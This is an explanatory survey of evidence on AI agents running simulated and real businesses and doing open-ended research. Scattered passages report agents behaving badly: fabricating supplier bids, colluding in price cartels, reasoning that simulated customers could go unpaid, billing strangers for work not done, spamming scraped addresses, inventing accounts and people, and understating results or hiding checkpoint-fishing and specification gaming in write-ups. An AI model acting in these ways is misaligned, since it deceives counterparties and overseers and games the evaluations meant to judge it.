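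Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline from the models of late 2024 and early 2025 to those of mid-to-late 2025, but the dates don't fit neatly. The versions of o3 and o4-mini they tested are dated the same day in April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 fell below the students' average. The version of Sonnet 4 is dated a month later. Within this group, lighter models did better than heavier ones of about the same age, so something about how companies build their largest models may matter more than the release date.

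The models may also have scored poorly because they pursued the wrong goal. Nobody told the students or the models whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth, so a model that aimed for profit could achieve it and still get a poor combined score. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. o3-mini, which had previously been successful, neglected the old battery, made losses and got fired. An unclear goal therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole shortfall, but giving the models the scoring formula would test this more directly.

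The students had their own advantage, because their innovation course covered this dilemma. They also played outside class, where some may have used AI. The exercise is a single scenario with one main lesson, and the same decisions always produce the same results. Still, it is reasonable evidence that higher science scores do not guarantee better strategy, because the most advanced models did better on graduate-level science questions but worse here. In CEO-Bench, by contrast, the most capable models earned by far the most. Together, the two tests do not settle whether more generally capable models manage companies better.

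### Vending machines and invented bids

Vending-Bench 2, from the start-up Andon Labs, tests agents on a much simpler business. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating, setting prices and handling complaints. According to the research group Epoch AI, some suppliers try to cheat and some deliveries never arrive. The score is the average final balance over five runs.

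TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported that Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times the record. But that figure is the company's own calculation, and no person appears to have earned that much.

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a round on 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some reports conflate the two tests, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which describes the $11,182 as the result of competition, although Opus 5 earned it in the version without rivals.

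TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, and according to an article summarised by TechFeed, it colluded with rival agents. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, all used deception to increase their balance. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found no case of such deception. It also earned less, which suggests that some of the earlier models' profit came from dishonesty, although the models differ in other ways too.

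Dishonesty may be more profitable in Vending-Bench than in a real business. Chen and colleagues object that a language model plays the suppliers and can reward promises no real supplier would accept. For example, an agent might offer to buy 10,000 cans next month in return for half price today. A real wholesaler would probably ask for a deposit, and would remember if the order never came. A language model playing the wholesaler may just agree, in which case the agent's profit measures how well it can persuade another model to accept a bad deal.

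CEO-Bench mostly avoids this problem by simulating its customers with formulas. An agent can't persuade a formula, but a formula can respond only to actions that its designer foresaw. If NovaMind's agent wanted to offer refunds, it would have no tool for doing so, and the formulas would not respond to the offer. AI-Radar's *YC-Bench* describes another simulated start-up, in which about 35% of clients secretly increase the amount of work after the agent has accepted a job. (This benchmark is unrelated to Benhenda's study of Y Combinator companies.)

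### A simulator is a closed-rule domain

Every simulated company is a closed-rule domain because it contains only the opportunities its designers put there. This is true even when they hide the rules from the player and add random events.

Anyone simulating the bicycle mechanic's business would have to decide how much couriers value a replacement bike within the hour. An agent could discover that value by trying different offers, but only if it had been written into the program. Otherwise, the best idea in the real business would earn nothing in the simulation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They found no reliable way to judge proposals for new kinds of product, so NovaMind's product can vary only in quality. Their agents can discover new groups of customers, but only by paying for market research that reveals groups from a prepared list. Simulations therefore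 test how well agents commit resources and revise those commitments, but not how well they conceive a business.

High scores will become even harder to interpret if AI companies train agents on simulations like these. A program can restart a simulated company as often as AlphaZero restarted its games, and the search through 24 versions of a simple rule already found one that beat every model. An agent trained on thousands of replays of one simulator might learn only which customers the designer made profitable. Training on many simulated companies with different hidden rules could teach more general habits, such as trying a new price on a few customers first or keeping a cash reserve. It is unclear whether such habits would carry over to real firms, because the experiments on transfer have mostly tested models on other tasks with checkable answers.

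In CEO-Bench, the same equations apply on all 500 days, yet most models lost money. A lack of stable patterns can't explain these losses, so they must have another cause, such as spending too fast, losing track of a plan from one week to the next or taking too long to learn what customers want. Better memory or more training might fix any of these problems. The results support the ceiling claim as applied to current systems, meaning models up to mid-2026.

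A defender of the ceiling claim could answer that a pattern helps only if the agent can find it in time. AlphaZero learned from millions of games, while an agent running NovaMind makes decisions for about 71 weeks and gets one attempt. Founders are in much the same position, so the first attempt is the most relevant one. Models are improving quickly on first attempts, though not reliably. GPT-5.5's best company ended with $33,000, and GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million. Without human players in the same simulation, we can't tell how close that is to what a good founder would achieve.

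Agents may also act differently in a simulation because they know that no real people are involved. Slides from a talk by Andon Labs, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), show Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A real manager who skipped such payments would soon have angry customers, so an agent's simulated profits and misconduct are both uncertain evidence of how it would run a real company. Andon Labs suggests making simulations more realistic or putting agents in the real world, and it has put them in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

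## Real shops and small businesses run by AI agents

Real customers can want things that a simulation's designers did not anticipate, and they can also choose not to come in. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of office vending machines, a shop, a café and 23 online businesses. The vending machines lost money at first, then mostly stopped losing it after changes to the model, its tools and its procedures. Every other business lost money, though the online ones had only a few days to earn any.

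### Project Vend begins with a fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the earliest of these trials. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs stocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

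Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but it was bad at pricing. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

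It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then began offering them again within days. It gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and later promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

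The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell below cost. Few of these mistakes involved uncertainty about the future. Customers gave Claudius the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought expertise requires, but it did not reliably learn from it. Anthropic blames weak memory, poor tools and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to agree to requests.

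### More tools, more agents and fewer losses

Anthropic's follow-up report in December 2025, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful business. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. The agent got a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory system now showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and mostly stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin.

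Anthropic also split the work among several agents. One designed and ordered T-shirts, stress balls and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought. Another agent, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 but understated the remaining gap by $63.55, giving it as $12,287.25.

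Seymour Cash, the agent acting as chief executive, was supposed to stop Claudius giving money away. Discounts did fall by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money in spite of Seymour Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so Seymour Cash provided little independent check on Claudius.

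A simpler change helped more. Anthropic made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a customer a price. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became realistic.

The agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a colleague named Mihir had won a vote, and Claudius announced him as the company's real chief executive. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters whom Anthropic let try the system talked it into giving away its whole inventory, and the business went bankrupt.

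So many things changed at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing for deals. The December report does not say whether its profit figures account for the cost of running the models or the time people spent getting the agents out of trouble.

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He offered no financial accounts or human comparison in the interview (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Even if he is right, judging what customers wanted was unusually easy because office workers told Claudius on Slack what they wanted to buy. People who pass an ordinary shop and see nothing they want just keep walking, so the shopkeeper doesn't learn what they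 would have bought.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a real business in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood, gave the agent $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The agent, called Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). People had chosen the location and the kind of business. Shop assistants do the physical work, such as greeting customers and restocking the shelves, according to *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026).

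SFist (2026) reported that Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work in it. Early visitors found no sign on the front and no price tags. The stock included two copies of a game resembling Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

*On Running a Real Business*, a blog post by Luna itself, is more favourable. Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna reported growing revenue, deals to sell local artists' work and a new book club. It also wrote that novelty would bring people in only once.

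Soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted that the shop could turn a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Four months later, the shop had still made no profit. The founders were right, but one forecast is weak evidence about Luna's judgment.

By mid-September the shop's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. Some of the $40,000 probably went on fitting out and stocking the shop rather than on running losses. SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and had to order a soda from Luna by telephone although a human clerk was standing at the counter.

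That clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna tracked deliveries and dealt with suppliers, but it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to pick it up. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to avoid leaving the shop unattended. The clerk still called Luna a "decent manager" because it was flexible about time off.

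In August Luna dismissed an employee for the first time, one who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Stan reports that Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

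### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 with an AI agent called Mona in charge, running at first on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with bakeries and advertised for staff, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). About 30 people applied, and Mona chose someone who had made coffee for four years over applicants with doctorates, which seems sensible.

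Mona handled the daily ordering badly. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered bread so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the odd purchases to the model's limited memory, because Mona lost access to old orders once they no longer fit in the text it could process.

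Memory failures don't explain all of the mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because fresh ones spoiled too quickly. It had remembered the problem but chosen a bad solution, because the tomatoes were for fresh sandwiches. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff said they would probably explode.

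Early sales looked promising. The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, and Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day. But many customers came out of curiosity, and start-up costs were high. An Associated Press report carried by PBS in May put sales at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a $21,000 budget, most of which had gone on one-off expenses.

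*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports different figures from June. A screen on the café's wall showed that a starting stake of 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, had shrunk to 18,486. Andon Labs may have added money since May. By June the company had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two managed the business. The barista said the new model was much stricter, checking supplies down to the box and asking whether staff had tried to sell customers a cinnamon bun. On the day of the reporter's visit, it had ordered no cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no way to get in.

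The novelty has since worn off. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Customers spent roughly 40 to 60 kronor each in the first two weeks. At that rate, ten sales bring in 400 to 600 kronor, which would not pay a barista for the day, so the café would lose money even if the model were free.

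### Online firms with no customers

An AI agent can do almost all the work of an online business itself. In July 2026 the research company Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app, $350 and a computer, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that after 24 hours the app had grown from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The experiment lost $447 in total. The agent made several useful changes to the app's code, and about 80% of its actions were commands typed into the command line. But it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and its programming skill did not help it solve that problem.

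In a larger trial that went worse, seven models each received $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Most of the agents were idle most of the time, and one stayed idle for more than 40 hours in a row. Together they used about $2,800 worth of computing but spent only about $360 of the $2,100 available, so they barely reached the stage of committing resources.

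The newest trial is the most relevant because the agents thought of the businesses themselves. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each founded five online firms. Each firm started with $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments and a web browser, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The rules banned human help and unsolicited messages, required delivery within 24 hours and excluded anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. The firms included Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money.

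| Model | Sales by its five firms | Total loss | Average loss per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra won by spending very little. An agent that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all three, so over such a short period the ranking mainly reflects caution. Fable's firms made 11 of the 12 sales and may have had the better start, even though they lost about $92 per sale.

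This trial comes closer than any earlier one to the conditions for refuting the in-principle version of the ceiling claim. A steady profit would have been strong evidence against that version. A loss in the first three days is much weaker evidence for it, because many good businesses also lose money that early. The rules also excluded most kinds of business. An agent with only a browser could not have noticed the couriers' broken bikes, as the bicycle mechanic did, or mended them.

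### Which mistakes are going away

Some of these were execution failures, in which the agent lost information, lacked a tool or acted on a lie. Others came from poor judgment about what to sell, whom to sell it to or when to stop.

| Failure | First phase of Project Vend (2025) | Later trials | Has it improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Tungsten cubes | Rare once the agent could see its costs | Yes |
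| Believing lies | Not a main cause of the losses | Fell for a false vote in 2025; rejected a forged letter in 2026 | Partly |
| Forgetting | Brought back discounts within days | Lost an attendance policy; forgot to announce an event | Little |
| Choosing what to sell | Coke Zero beside a free supply | Shop stock that few people wanted | No clear sign |
| Finding customers | Unnecessary in an office | 12 sales by 23 online firms | No clear sign |
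| Knowing when to stop | Kept selling Coke Zero | Hardly tested | Unknown |

About 25 *Fortune* journalists took part in a 2026 trial of Andon Labs' purchasing agent. One of them used an AI to forge a letter on hotel stationery to make a forbidden order look official, and the agent turned it down. But Lichtenberg reports that the agent also lost track of several orders when dozens arrived at once, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before it was needed.

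Execution has therefore improved more than judgment, but newer models account for only part of the improvement. Showing an agent its costs or making it follow a checklist also works with an old model. The trials also got harder as the models got better. A model that chose good snacks for an office in 2025 might have stocked the San Francisco shop just as badly as Luna did, and nobody has had old and new models run the same shop.

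The agents have had little chance to show whether they can tell when to give up on a failing business. An ordinary shopkeeper who had lost $40,000 in five months might close or start selling something else, but Andon Labs has a reason to keep an unprofitable shop open because it wants to see what the agent does.

As in CEO-Bench, a lack of stable patterns can't explain these failures. Demand for candles among passers-by in San Francisco did not suddenly disappear, and the fact that eggs need cooking does not change. The failures are evidence for the current-systems version, but they don't show whether agents would still struggle if they could remember their orders and find customers.

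### Publicity, subsidies and the missing human shopkeeper

Publicity makes the sales hard to interpret. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, complains that the San Francisco shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs, and admits that reporting on it helps the company. Newspapers around the world have given both businesses free advertising that no ordinary café gets. The fall in the café's trade between April and November suggests how much this publicity helped at first.

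Andon Labs also supplies help that an independent business would have to pay for, such as engineers to repair the agent's software and staff to step in when it gets stuck. Other features of the trials put the agents at a disadvantage. Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius for fun, and the San Francisco shop must have lost some sales because of the rule about buying by telephone.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no person has run a matching business. New shops and cafés often fail under human owners, and a human with $100,000 and the same lease might have lost more than Luna. Comparing it with one human-run shop would not settle much, because luck and location matter so much to a small business. Suppose that first-year profits typically vary by $50,000 from shop to shop and that human managers earn $25,000 more than agents on average. Researchers would need about 64 shops of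 each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Vending machines would be a cheaper place to start. A company that owns a few hundred could randomly assign half to an agent and half to its usual managers, then subtract the cost of the model and all human help from the agent's profits.

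## Scientific discovery: solving stated problems and choosing new ones

A matched trial of shops would be slow and expensive, but science already combines work that can be checked automatically with work that depends on judgment. A mathematician trying to prove a stated conjecture has a fixed goal and can have a computer check the proof, while a scientist deciding what to study next has no such goal or check. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That year, agents that had to plan and redirect their own research projects produced papers that experts rejected.

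### Proofs of two famous conjectures

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, links the prime numbers to the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. If so, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x* times the logarithm of *x*.

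On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows. People still had to check that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library confirmed the proof and declared their "full confidence" in it (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

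People chose the problem, and neither Alpöge nor Claude had to judge whether it was worth working on. Mathematicians had known for more than a century that the hypothesis mattered, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof.

Alpöge also helped choose the approach. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof required extensive guidance over several months, and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, an account that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The two accounts are compatible, but nobody has published a test in which Claude worked on the problem without Alpöge, or with a less gifted mathematician, so we can't tell how much guidance it needed.

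The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how close a fast method can get to the best answer to a hard problem. One such problem is dividing the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few experts believe.

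OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version in Lean. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

Some of the other results that OpenAI released that day contained errors, which came to light within a day. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

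### Does inventing a construction take judgment?

Moshkovitz's assessment counts against one argument for the in-principle version of the ceiling claim, that a system trained on existing text can only recombine it. A defender could reply that the new construction recombines older ideas, but by that standard so did the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which drew on Otto Lilienthal's data.

Finding a proof also takes some judgment that no proof checker can supply. Lean can verify a finished step, but it can't determine whether that step will help complete the proof. Whoever is looking for the proof has to decide which unfinished ideas are worth another week of work. In this respect, working on a long proof is more like building a young company than playing chess, where AlphaZero could search hundreds of continuations before each move.

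However, a conjecture states exactly what a successful construction must do. A system can try thousands of bad ideas and lose little but computing time, and it needs only one that passes the check. The bicycle mechanic had no such statement against which to test the idea of weekly rentals. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can produce new ideas, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a good one when there is no way to check it.

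The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Much of a founder's work can't be definitely tested, or can be tested only by spending money on a trial.

Mathematicians also want a proof to show them what to study next, and many complain that they can't learn from this one, which Landymore reports would fill about 60,000 pages. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so passing the check is no evidence of insight into new questions. But Alpöge admitted making the proof long on purpose and thought most of it was probably unnecessary, so its length is poor evidence of how clear a proof Claude could write if asked.

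### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery in AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Without internet access, the models had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

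On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the extra time and excluding gains that did not come from the method. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated how well their methods worked, because they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Suppose a useless method scores 50% on average, and luck typically moves each run's score by one point. The best of ten runs will then score about 51.5% on average. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned these runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. A company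 that wanted to use such research would have to pay someone to check every result.

The models failed at this task even though it had a numerical score, so the difference between checkable and open-ended work does not fully explain where AI does well. The time each check takes also matters. Testing a training method on a language model takes many hours of computing, so 3,000 hours allow relatively few attempts. Fable 5 did much better where attempts were quick. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one processor. A full attempt takes only seconds, and Fable 5 did best of the three models tested, though according to the title it also exploited loopholes in the task.

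A low score does not measure inventiveness alone, because models can fall short even when they know the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had apparently memorised the SDPO paper, but neither fully matched its results. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

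The human standard was also unusually high, because SDPO is a published success and many human projects end without one. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and 3,000 hours of computing, and would include the teams that found nothing. Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may have handicapped it in this test, though it is unclear how much.

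### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent research questions with no numerical target. They took the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to answer each question and write its own paper. One of the original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded it.

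They chose this method because acceptance by a conference is a noisy measure. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting twenty would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

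One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a GPU budget and full web access.

The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. But the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

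The agents also began with sensible ideas, which both graders found similar to their own early approaches. They then struggled to decide which ideas deserved more work. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the required kind could work. It never changed course again, although more than 100 hours remained.

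The experiments behind these decisions were too small to support them. If a small experiment detects a good idea only 20% of the time, a researcher who drops every idea that fails once will discard 80% of the good ones. The bicycle mechanic would make the same mistake by concluding from three couriers' refusals that no courier would ever rent a bike.

The agents could conceive ideas, but they were poor at the other two parts of entrepreneurial judgment: estimating the ideas' prospects, and committing resources and revising those commitments. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

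AI reviewers had already found many of the flaws that the human graders later criticised, so lack of information was not the main obstacle. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they treated a fatal flaw in the data much like a minor wording problem. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

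Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its maker's programming tool, in case their own software had limited the agent. Sol found better data but again produced no new contribution. It spent almost all its money in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred the methods they had chosen. Members of the core team, which includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team acknowledges in the paper that this could have influenced the design. It published its logs for one project so others can check its interpretation.

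Also, no human attempted the questions in six days. The original researchers had worked for months and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults, since the agents left resources unused. That is convincing for these agents, but it doesn't show how often a capable researcher would succeed in six days. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they could not report that the project was not ready, as a sensible researcher might have done.

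### What researchers delegate at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on a much larger number of tasks, which its own researchers gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
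|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The agents also succeeded on longer tasks more often than they would if errors simply compounded. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, with independent failures, a 46% success rate on each would mean about 21% for both, but the agents achieved 35%. They may repair some of their mistakes, or some projects may suit them from beginning to end.

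Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. This gap is another reason not to treat all coding as easy, checkable work, even though programming is supposed to be AI's strength. Code that passes its tests can still be too slow or hard to fit into a large system.

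None of these percentages measures the choice of what to study. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

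The division of labour between people and agents may be changing. According to The Rundown AI, staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

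Anthropic describes a smaller human role than OpenAI does. It estimates that people make a single-digit percentage of directional decisions between major changes of approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The two accounts may be compatible, because the percentage counts every decision equally. A person who makes one decision in twenty might still choose the project, while an agent makes the other nineteen about how to carry it out.

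In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 university scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring a broad area, the scientists often asked the AI to suggest what to investigate. When developing a particular research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or criticise it. These findings are evidence of how scientists prefer to work, and perhaps of what they enjoy, but they do not show whether AI's questions are better or worse than the scientists' own.

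### Ideas that look good on paper

One experiment compared AI's research ideas with people's after researchers had carried them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang recruited 43 experts in language processing. Each expert received an idea at random, from either another expert or a language model, and spent more than 100 hours on it before writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

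Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones before anyone had carried the ideas out. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI's early advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The reviewers had apparently been impressed by proposals whose weaknesses became obvious only in practice.

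This study resembles an experiment that nobody has run on business ideas. Its result is another reason to distrust studies that only grade AI-written business plans. However, the result is dated because the ideas came from a 2024 model. With only 43 projects, the study could also have missed moderate differences between the two groups. Repeating it with a 2026 model would show whether AI's ideas now hold up better.

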